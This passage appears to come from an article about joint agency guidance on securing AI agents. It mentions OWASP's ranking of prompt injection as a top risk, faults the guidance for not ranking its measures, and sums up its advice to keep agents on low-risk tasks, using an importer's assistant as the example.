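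OWASP, a community project best known for its lists of web security risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks to applications built on language models. The joint guidance warns that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI may miss some risks unique to agents. It recommends OWASP's newer list for agents and NIST's risk management framework for AI as further reading.

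The agencies list dozens of measures without ranking them or estimating how much each one reduces the risk, so a small firm can't tell from the guidance where to start. Their clearest advice is that organizations should give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Under that rule, the importer's assistant could still convert currencies, but a person would have to make the payments, and the assistant probably shouldn't have access to the customer database.
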